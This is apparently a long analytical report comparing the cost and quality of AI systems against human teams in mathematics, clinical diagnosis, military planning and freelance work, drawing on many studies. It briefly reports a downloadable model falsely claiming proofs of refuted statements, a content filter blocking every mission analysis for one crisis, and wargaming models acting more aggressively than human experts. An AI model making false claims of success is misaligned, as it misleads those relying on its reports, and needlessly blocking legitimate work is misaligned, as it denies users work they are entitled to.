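At the IMO, the ratio depends mostly on the cost of marking. A client content with a gold-medal score could use DeepSeek V4 Flash for 12 cents, which would give a ratio of about 11,000 before marking. An hour of marking would reduce it to 10, hardly better than with GPT-5.6 Sol, which costs 27 times as much. If GPT-5.6 Sol needed ten runs to get full marks and an expert marked every one, the ratio would be about 1. Ten runs is a pessimistic assumption, given how many groups have reproduced the perfect score, but Cline doesn't say how many attempts it needed.

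The Putnam ratios are lower because writing a proof in Lean is extra work for the machine, but a Lean proof costs the client very little to check.

### Earlier forecasts

AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues for a 2017 paper expected machines to match the best Putnam competitors in about 2051. In December 2025, AxiomProver solved all 12 problems on a Putnam exam, but it needed extra time for four of them, and solving eight might not have beaten the top students. Even if machines don't match the top students until the next exam, the forecast date will have been about 25 years too late.

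Epoch's forecast, over a shorter period, was much more accurate. After its 2025 contest it thought AI would probably pass the human range of 30–50% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and by mid-2026 the best score on those tiers was 87%. But near-term progress could still surprise experts. In December 2025, *Seed-Prover 1.5* described ByteDance's systems as "still some distance away" from helping with important open problems, and five months later an OpenAI model solved one.

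### Beyond the examination

Unlike a research mathematician, an examination candidate knows that each problem has a fairly short solution that somebody has already found.

First Proof is the closest thing to an examination in research mathematics. It gives AI systems problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. In its October 2026 round, each system had 24 hours and no human help. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a program that calls the same model many times and checks the model's work, solved nine for $1,888.

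Checking the answers cost far more than finding them. Thirty experts spent two days checking the work of five systems. If they worked eight hours a day and each system answered every question, checking took nearly ten expert-hours per solution, or $1,440 at METR's rate, compared with $3.60 for one of Astra's attempts. Including checking, an accepted solution cost about $2,060 with Astra and $1,810 with ProofCouncil, so ProofCouncil was cheaper per accepted solution even though it cost 50 times as much to run. If human solutions cost the same to check, a person who always succeeded would have to solve each problem in about four hours to match Astra's cost. Few mathematicians could do that across ten problems in different fields, so the machines had probably passed parity here too.

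AI systems have also solved problems that people had not. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and that in July a mathematician working with Fable 5 presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gave results on ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reports that the company released 722 papers of AI-made solutions in October. The Navier–Stokes solution took much more computing, equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent.

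OpenAI's $2,000 figure leaves out the problems its model failed to solve. A test with a fixed list of problems gives a better idea of the full cost. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős that he considered both important and difficult, and Epoch AI allowed each model $300 and 72 hours per problem. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and that the four other models solved none. Astra's whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved five for a total of more than $220,000, or $44,000 each. Having to write every proof in Lean probably held it back. The unit distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

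Proving a statement is also only part of a mathematician's job. Axiom describes research as introducing definitions, building theories and deciding how to look at a problem, whereas an olympiad problem comes with a fixed statement. People chose the problems in all of these tests, and none required a machine to run a project for years and decide along the way what was worth proving.

Researchers also have to notice when the statement they are trying to prove is false. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tests this by asking models to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. On the August 2026 set, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved one, while the best freely downloadable model sometimes claimed it had.

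Machines are still weak at explaining their results. First Proof's reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of the negative scores they gave ProofCouncil were for the quality of its writing. AxiomProver's answer to one Putnam problem is 1,061 lines of case-by-case checking, whereas one of Axiom's mathematicians had found a proof of the same result that fits in a single picture.

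## How close are machines to matching human teams in medical care?

AI systems now diagnose difficult written cases more accurately than general doctors, but machines are still a long way from running a clinic by themselves. They are much closer to matching humans in the parts of medical care that consist of talking and reasoning than in the parts that require physical work.

| Part of care | How far machines alone have competed with humans |
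|---|---|
| Taking a history | With patient actors; with real patients, only while a doctor watched and with no rival human interview |
| Diagnosis | On written cases and with patient actors; with real patients, against clinicians who usually had the AI's notes |
| Choosing tests and treatment | On written cases and with patient actors; with real patients, only on paper |
| Procedures | Single stages of operations, mostly on tissue from dead animals |
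| Nursing | No known contest |
| Follow-up | With patient actors over several visits; for repeat prescriptions, doctors have checked the AI's decisions |

### Diagnosis and the cost of tests

Microsoft has run the most detailed test of both accuracy and cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers and test results, making up plausible results for any test the original article didn't mention. Another model grades the diagnosis and accepts it if any errors would leave treatment largely unchanged.

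Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One argues against the leading diagnosis and another objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

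The human side was 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked alone on the 56 most recent cases and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Microsoft barred them from using search engines, language models and all other outside sources, partly because the published answers are online.

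| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best doctor got 41% right. The AI figures cover all 304 cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 that the doctors saw.

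The dollar figures in the table add up the list prices of the tests each side ordered, plus a flat $300 for each visit, whether a doctor or a machine asks the questions. They leave out the cost of the teams themselves. Running the model cost about 15 cents a case, while a doctor's 11.8 minutes would cost about $30 at the $150 an hour used earlier for skilled work, or about 200 times as much. But the tests still have to be paid for, and the bill for tests and visits was only 19% lower with MAI-DxO than with the doctors.

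Dividing each bill by the share of correct answers gives about $14,900 per correct diagnosis for the doctors and $3,000 for MAI-DxO, a cost ratio of about 5. This is very rough, because a clinic can't recognise a wrong diagnosis and try again. The doctors also couldn't consult textbooks or colleagues, as they could in a clinic. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected to this in *AI vs doctors*, and argued that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

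A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, partly answers this objection. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that MAI-DxO scored 83%, while doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% when they could use textbooks and internet searches. Lifting the ban on these resources closed about a quarter of the gap. On a separate set of cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

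The doctors still worked alone, whereas a hospital would pass such cases to specialists or a team. Nori and colleagues asked whether AI systems should be compared with individual doctors or with hospital teams. The choice matters a great deal when budgets are equal, because specialists' advice is cheap compared with tests. Three hours of specialists' time at $300 an hour would add $900 to the doctors' bill of $2,963, and might raise their accuracy far above 36%. Microsoft's study is good evidence that a machine can beat a lone generalist on hard cases, but it doesn't show that one can match a hospital team.

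MAI-DxO's low costs also aren't typical of AI systems. Without the panel, o3's costs were 2.6 times the doctors'. In another 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the ones doctors chose (Xi 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). A clinic that replaced its doctors with an ordinary chatbot could therefore spend more per patient, even after saving nearly all of the doctors' pay.

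### AI systems with real patients

Google has tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, in a working clinic, after earlier tests with patient actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which ran at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent-care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinic passed the transcript to the clinician due to see them. Ninety-eight of the patients kept their appointments.

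Eight weeks later, three doctors used each patient's records to settle on a final diagnosis. AMIE's first choice had been right in 56% of cases, and its list of up to seven possibilities had included the right answer in 90%. Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were. But they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective, which fits the evidence that AI systems order too many tests.

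This study compared AI alone with clinicians who had AI help, since most of the clinicians who answered a survey had been able to read AMIE's notes before the visit, and no group of clinicians worked without the notes. The clinicians could also examine their patients, while AMIE had only a text chat. In about half of the cases, the "right" answer was a clinician's judgement that no test had confirmed. These conditions all favoured the clinicians, so AMIE's near-equal ratings are impressive for a system built on Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

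The study is much less encouraging on cost. A doctor watched every chat over a video link, ready to stop it, and spoke to the patient afterwards. No supervisor had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they corrected or added to as many as six chats. An interview that needs a doctor's full attention costs more than one the doctor conducts alone. Machines would save money only if one doctor could supervise many chats at once, or if the chats needed no supervision.

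For follow-up care, the evidence still comes from tests with actors playing patients. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE and a group of 21 primary care doctors each managed 100 simulated patients over several visits. Specialists judged AMIE's management no worse than the doctors' overall and its plans more precise. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) extended the tests to video calls, in which the system can watch a patient's breathing and talk them through a physical examination. According to Google Research, Google has also launched a nationwide randomised trial in virtual care with the American provider Included Health.

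AI has come closest to practising medicine by itself in Utah, where the company Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions in January 2026. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot that covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can only renew what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for up to 90 days, and doctors review its decisions for the first 250 patients.

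Utah published results for the first five months of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot while doctors were still checking the system's work. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 100 requests, the system therefore recommended six or seven renewals that the doctors disagreed with. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. No doctors processed the same requests independently, so nobody knows how often two doctors would have disagreed.

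The only available price, $4 a renewal, comes from a little-known website, techdatorom (2026). At $150 an hour, that would buy 96 seconds of a doctor's time. If the price is accurate, the machine is cheaper than a doctor who reads the patient's record and asks a few questions, but not cheaper than one who approves routine renewals at a glance. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, which would make the machine's job more like the doctor's.

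### Do test cases flatter machines?

A common objection to these results is that test cases leave out much of what makes medicine hard. In Microsoft's exercise, the patient's side of the conversation was accurate and complete. Every patient had a disease notable enough for a journal to publish the case, so the exercise couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a rare illness. Real patients are also less predictable. Two people had to drop out of the AMIE study because they wanted to discuss a different problem from the one in their appointment record.

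The best trial evidence on this objection comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors. A program called AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, reads their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to read a red warning but may ignore the advice. Both of Penda's studies compare clinicians who use the AI with clinicians who don't, and neither tests the AI alone.

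The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with an AI decision-support program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But independent doctors counted the errors by reading the clinicians' notes, so a program that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could lower the count without changing the care. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

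Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the program and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The notes were clearly better in the AI group. The program cost four cents a patient and did not shorten the median consultation, which lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

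So the objection is partly right, because a large gain on paper became a small or non-existent gain for patients. But the AI's advice may not have been at fault. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232, and the panel thought the clinicians' decision about how far to follow it was unjustified in 716. An AI system working alone might therefore have done better than these mixed teams. It might also have done more harm, because the panel found 42 pieces of advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and no clinician would have been there to overrule them.

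### Procedures and nursing

Much of medicine requires someone to touch the patient. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Penda visit in which the program flagged a risk from a clinical officer's notes on an infant. The officer had to check by listening to the infant's heart with a stethoscope. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

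Surgical robots have begun to work without a surgeon controlling them, but only for parts of an operation. In the best-known experiment, in 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested a robot system, SRT-H, on eight gallbladders from dead pigs. It clipped and cut the duct and artery in all eight without human intervention, but more slowly than a surgeon would. Removing a gallbladder also involves peeling it off the liver. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) describes a different robot that automated that stage, again on pig livers outside the body.

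Living tissue is harder to operate on because it bleeds and moves with breathing. Saeidi, Opfermann and Kam (2021), in *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*, had a robot sew together the ends of a bowel in living pigs. A human operator chose among plans the robot proposed, and the robot then did much of the work by itself. In tests outside the body, it was more consistent and accurate than expert surgeons. This study is the closest thing to a contest between a surgical robot and people, but it covered only one task, and a person still chose the plan.

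Newer work has brought better hardware and more training data. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports two gallbladder removals in live pigs by humanoid robots, with a surgeon steering the instruments from a console. The team placed the clips by conventional keyhole surgery because no clipping tool fitted the robot, and engineers repeatedly adjusted the robot's position. *SurgVIL* (2026) describes a way to train surgical robots on public videos of operations, which are far more plentiful than recordings from the robots. These experiments did not test preparing the patient, giving the anaesthetic or coping with complications, which a machine team would also have to do.

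Machines have shown the least ability in nursing. Hospitals use delivery robots such as Diligent Robotics' Moxi to fetch supplies and carry samples, which saves nurses some walking. Software can take over some conversations with patients. Brodeur and colleagues mention agents from Hippocratic AI that handle low-risk ones and hand over to a nurse when necessary. There seems to be no trial comparing nurses with robots that washed, turned, fed and watched over patients on their own. The cost of the robots would also count against the machine team, as it does in other physical work.

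### What a fair trial of a whole clinic would need

An equal-budget trial would give a machine clinic and a human clinic the same sum to look after similar groups of people for a year. The organisers should randomly assign people, rather than individual visits, to the clinics, because a clinic could otherwise improve its figures by seeing patients briefly and often. Each budget should cover tests, drugs and premises as well as staff or computing. It should also cover hospital care that results from the clinic's mistakes, or a clinic that ordered too few tests would appear to save money.

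A virtual machine clinic could open today, but one that covered all of primary care couldn't, because it would have no reliable way to take blood or examine an abdomen. In a comparison of virtual clinics, the human and machine teams would both see patients by text and video, and buy blood tests and scans from the same outside laboratory at the same price. The result would apply to a clinic's advice and prescribing, not to its hands-on care. If an on-call doctor had to change a patient's treatment, that patient would count as a failure for the machines.

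The main outcome should be patients' health, judged by people who don't know which clinic treated them. Scores based on notes would favour whichever team writes better notes. Fourteen days is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but not whether a clinic has controlled someone's diabetes or missed a cancer.

Serious failures are rare, so the trial would have to be large. If a fraction p of patients do badly under human care, and the organisers want to rule out a machine clinic that is worse by a margin d, each clinic needs about

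n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

patients. The factor of 15.7 gives the trial an 80% chance of confirming that the machines are as good when they really are, and a 2.5% chance of passing machines that are worse by exactly d. With Penda's failure rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, n is about 12,300. The two clinics together would need nearly 25,000 patients, more than two and a half times as many as Penda enrolled.

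A trial would need even more patients to detect harms. Six patients died during the Penda trial, and reviewers blamed none of the deaths on the program. At that death rate, a trial would need about 51,000 patients to rule out a doubling of deaths at a machine clinic. It would also need to count the harm from treating healthy people, such as needless biopsies and drugs, which Microsoft's cases couldn't reveal.

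A test should include the patients a clinic normally sees. The AMIE study excluded emergencies, pregnant women, people with mental health problems, people whose main language wasn't English and anyone without a suitable computer. Its participants were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. These exclusions were sensible for a first safety test, but a human clinic has to deal with everyone, and the difficult minority may account for much of its cost.

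Both clinics should also carry the same liability. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Human clinicians get no such exemption, so this amounts to a subsidy for the machine. In a fair trial, each clinic would buy insurance against the same claims at a market price, although insurers have little experience to base the machines' price on. If one visit in 10,000 led to a $1 million payout, insurance would have to cost at least $100 a visit, or 2,500 times what Penda's program cost per patient.

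## How close are machines to matching human teams in military planning?

In one US Air Force experiment, the best AI tool produced workable plans about twice as often as military crews did. But it handled only one step of the planning, and people had prepared its data. Nobody appears to have published a contest in which a machine team and a human staff each planned a whole operation. In such a contest, unlike in an examination or a clinic trial, an opponent would be trying to make the plan fail.

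### What a planning staff produces

A planning staff turns an order from a higher headquarters into a plan that its forces can carry out. War on the Rocks describes the usual planning team as a temporary group of officers from operations, intelligence, logistics, communications and other fields. The team begins with an assessment, which the US military calls mission analysis, that sets out the problem, the limits on what the force may do, the known facts, the assumptions and the questions the commander still needs answered. It then develops several ways to carry out the mission, called courses of action, and compares their advantages and risks, often by wargaming them. Once the commander chooses one, the staff writes the order.

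DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the US military was looking for AI software to summarise information, draft plans and orders, and test and compare courses of action.

Writing the order is probably the easiest part to automate. During a US Army brigade's training exercise in Louisiana, a program transcribed 20 minutes of staff discussion, and an AI tool turned the transcript into a draft order within half an hour, according to the Modern War Institute. The officers had already worked out what the order should say, so the tool only saved them the work of drafting it.

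### The Air Force's experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams built planning tools in a couple of weeks, and military crews tried them on simulated problems. Breaking Defense reported that in the first experiment, AI aids sped up a staff's decisions sevenfold.

In the second, people using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The tools were thus about 400 times as fast per plan. But Major General Robert Claude said that some of the machine plans wouldn't have worked, and that the errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suited the weather. The official account, U.S. Department of War's *Air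 Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be true if many of the human plans were unworkable too.

The third experiment, in September 2025, suggests that machines may have matched human teams at producing courses of action. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain typically took about 19 minutes, and evaluators judged only 48% of their plans workable. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

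Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under time pressure. The crews also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, much of which people forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it so that its software could read it. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and human crews in general, and the best crew may have done much better than 48%.

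Even so, the tools were probably far beyond parity on this one step. Suppose a crew of three, at the $150 an hour used earlier, takes 19 minutes per plan, a machine plan costs $1 in computing, and an officer spends five minutes checking each plan, whether it comes from the crew or the machine. A workable plan then costs $323 from the crew and $14 from the machine, a ratio of 23. If the crew wrote three plans in those 19 minutes, the ratio would be about 9. If preparing the tool took five engineers two weeks, it would cost another $60,000, and the savings would cover that after about 200 plans at the higher ratio.

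The Air Force divides producing an executable plan into 13 steps, and generating courses of action is only one of them. If a machine got each step right 97% of the time and nobody corrected its mistakes, about two-thirds of its plans would contain no errors.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three steps, with tools from different companies passing data to one another. One officer said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now finish five or six, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further DASH experiment in July, which compared crews with and without tools. Both 2026 experiments tested mixed teams, so they provide less evidence than the 2025 figures about whether machines match human teams.

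### Language models on the assessment

Machines seem weaker at the assessment, which every later step depends on. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. The models had to write a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words. Another language model marked their work against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by planning experts.

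The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58% for points stated in a single document, 49% for points that combined several facts, and 33% for judgements the model had to infer. In one crisis, the US president had ordered a mission to protect civilians while staff prepared a separate plan for regime change, and one requirement was to notice that the two had to be kept apart. About six in ten failures were omissions. The average analysis contained three to five mistakes that the experts had warned against, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every analysis it wrote for one of the crises.

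Cost is not holding the models back. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that a human team needs a week or more to write such a document. Five people working 40 hours each would cost $30,000. A model that reads the longest set of documents and reasons at some length might use 100,000 tokens, which would cost $5 even if every token were billed at GPT-6 Astra's launch price for output. Spending more hardly helps. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort from low to high, the models used 10 to 100 times as many reasoning tokens, but their scores changed by at most 0.08 on a scale where a perfect analysis scores 1, and sometimes fell. This fits Cunningham's view that agents either do a task cheaply or can't do it at all.

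We don't know whether 62% is below the human level, because no human staff wrote an analysis for comparison. Real staffs also leave things out, and half of the crews' plans in the third DASH experiment were unworkable.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war targeting staff, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely considered the most efficient in US history. Maven is software that gathers intelligence from many sources and helps staff identify and prioritise possible targets.

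If each person costs $300,000 a year, the larger staff costs $600 million and the smaller one $6 million. Software adds little to the smaller staff's cost. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the Pentagon's 2027 budget request for Maven and a companion system at $2.3 billion and estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, or roughly $29,000 per user. On these figures, the smaller staff and its software would cost about a ninetieth as much as the larger staff.

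That is a huge saving in labour, but the small cell was a mixed team. The software highlights images for analysts to review, and commanders decide what to do. Without its 20 people, the cell would have produced no approved decisions, so the result doesn't show that an all-machine staff is close to matching a human one. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar design at the US Army's staff college, which compared 14 students working in the traditional way with two students who had AI agents.

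The hundredfold figure is a loose comparison even for a mixed team, because the 2003 staff worked in a real war and the corps in exercises, and satellites and communications improved over the two decades between them. More recently, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have managed before, according to CSIS. That number measures the staff's output but doesn't show whether its choices were right.

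### Why plans are hard to score

Military plans are hard to test because wars are rare and can't be fought again with a different plan, so most studies ask experts to rate them. For example, *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports that a panel of 47 senior strategists gave its model's scenarios 8.4 out of 10. That score shows that the strategists found the scenarios convincing, but not that the strategies would succeed.

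Experts also disagree with one another. Four trained planners independently checked the same 190 items for *MA-Bench* and split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A machine's rank among human staffs could change simply because different planners marked it.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, play a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. OpenAI models played the same game separately, with instructions to imitate a team of people. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The newer models played less like the experts, but this doesn't make them worse, because the designers had made sure that no action was best. The study found that the models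 could be more aggressive than people. They were also poor stand-ins for human players, because they played much the same way when told that their team members were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths".

A simulator can at least produce a result. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used a language model to generate courses of action for a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II, and compared its performance with that of a human expert and other algorithms. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026) reports that the US Army has since included the program in a large field experiment, with the aim of cutting planning from days or hours to seconds. But a plan can win in a simulator by exploiting the simulator's errors.

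### Parity against an opponent

In a contest, performance is the win rate. If a machine staff and a human staff have the same planning budget, command equal forces and swap sides between games, the machines reach parity when they win half the games. A contest has no accepted result to put a price on, so a natural definition of the cost ratio is the factor by which the humans' budget would have to grow for them to get back to winning half the games.

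The win rate by itself doesn't reveal this ratio. Economists often model contests with a formula like this one:

machines' chance of winning = r^k / (r^k + 1)

Here r is the cost ratio, and k measures how much the outcome depends on planning rather than on luck, terrain or other factors planners can't control.

| How much planning matters | r = 1.1 | r = 2 | r = 10 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
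| Little (k = 0.2) | 50.5% | 53% | 61% | 80% |
| Moderately (k = 1) | 52% | 67% | 91% | 99.9% |
| A great deal (k = 5) | 62% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A machine staff that is only twice as cost-effective wins almost every time if planning matters a great deal, and a thousandfold advantage adds almost nothing, but a staff with that thousandfold advantage still loses one game in five if planning matters little. There seems to be no public estimate of k, the strength of the link between spending and win rate, for military planning. Researchers could estimate it by varying one side's budget and measuring how its win rate changes. The cost-effectiveness ratio has no finite value in some contests, such as chess, where no budget would let people without computers win half their games against the best programs.

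Small advantages can also add up. A staff with a 55% chance of winning each exchange has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 exchanges, if the exchanges are independent. But a test would need about 780 games to have an 80% chance of telling a 55% win rate from an even match, which would take a human staff 15 years at one game a week.

Machines can play wargames against each other much faster than people can, and *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that an Air Force official predicted on November 30 that AI would transform military wargames. But results against one opponent may not carry over to another. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played 21 games as leaders in a nuclear crisis. Claude Sonnet 4 won five of six games against Gemini 3 Flash but only three of six against GPT-5.2, winning all three without a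 deadline and losing all three with one. GPT-5.2 won three of its six games against Gemini 3 Flash. No people played, so there is no human win rate to compare with these results.

How well machines perform compared with people depends on the game. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), the best AI team won 25.6% of 90 episodes against human teams, well short of parity. In a simple repeated game, *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that several leading models won more often than people against computer opponents, mainly because they spotted the opponents' patterns sooner, though people eventually won about as often. Machines could therefore have an advantage in a short contest that disappears in a longer one, especially if the human staff learned to predict a machine that always planned in the same way.

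### Is faster planning better planning?

Faster planning is most useful when information goes out of date quickly. The US military plans its daily air missions on a 72-hour cycle, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI could shorten it and reduce the number of staff needed. Speed can also leave more time for analysis. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, who founded the project behind Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In the third DASH experiment, the best tool planned faster and its plans were more often workable.

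But people still have to choose among the plans. In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output. A commander needs only one good plan per problem, so extra plans help only if the software can rank them reliably. Quick checks are also likely to miss omissions, the most common failure in *MA-Bench*, because the text that is there can all be correct.

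Speed could also affect how officers think. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) call the effect of generative AI on human thinking and decisions "unexplored", even though the Army has experimented with the technology for several years. Scale AI, which sells planning software to the military, wants every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without it, because senior leaders lack credible proof of which tools improve plans.

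Faster planning is most likely to help with routine work that people or software can check quickly, such as rescheduling flights after an airfield closes. It helps less with deciding what the problem is or whether to act at all, where the models make most of their omissions and a mistake can start a wider war. After the July 2026 experiment, Ohlund said that the future of the work "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time" and that crews would increasingly face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

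## How much ordinary paid computer work can machines do at human quality and cost?

Machines now match or beat experienced professionals on most office tasks that come with full instructions. But the best AI agent with a published score produces work a client would accept on fewer than one in six freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs. Both results come from tests based on work that people do for pay, so the price of the human work is known, unlike in examinations and military exercises.

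### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often an AI agent can complete a whole freelance project by itself. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the finished work.

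The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. Together, the projects took people more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000, so the freelancers earned little more than $20 an hour on average. That is about a seventh of the $150 an hour used earlier for skilled technical work, so the freelancers are much harder to undercut than engineers or doctors.

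An agent gets the brief and the files and works without help. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them think that its work meets the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time in the original study, but that means little when agents fail almost every project. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

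The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. The six it completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper work. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 raised the record to 4.2% in early 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5.

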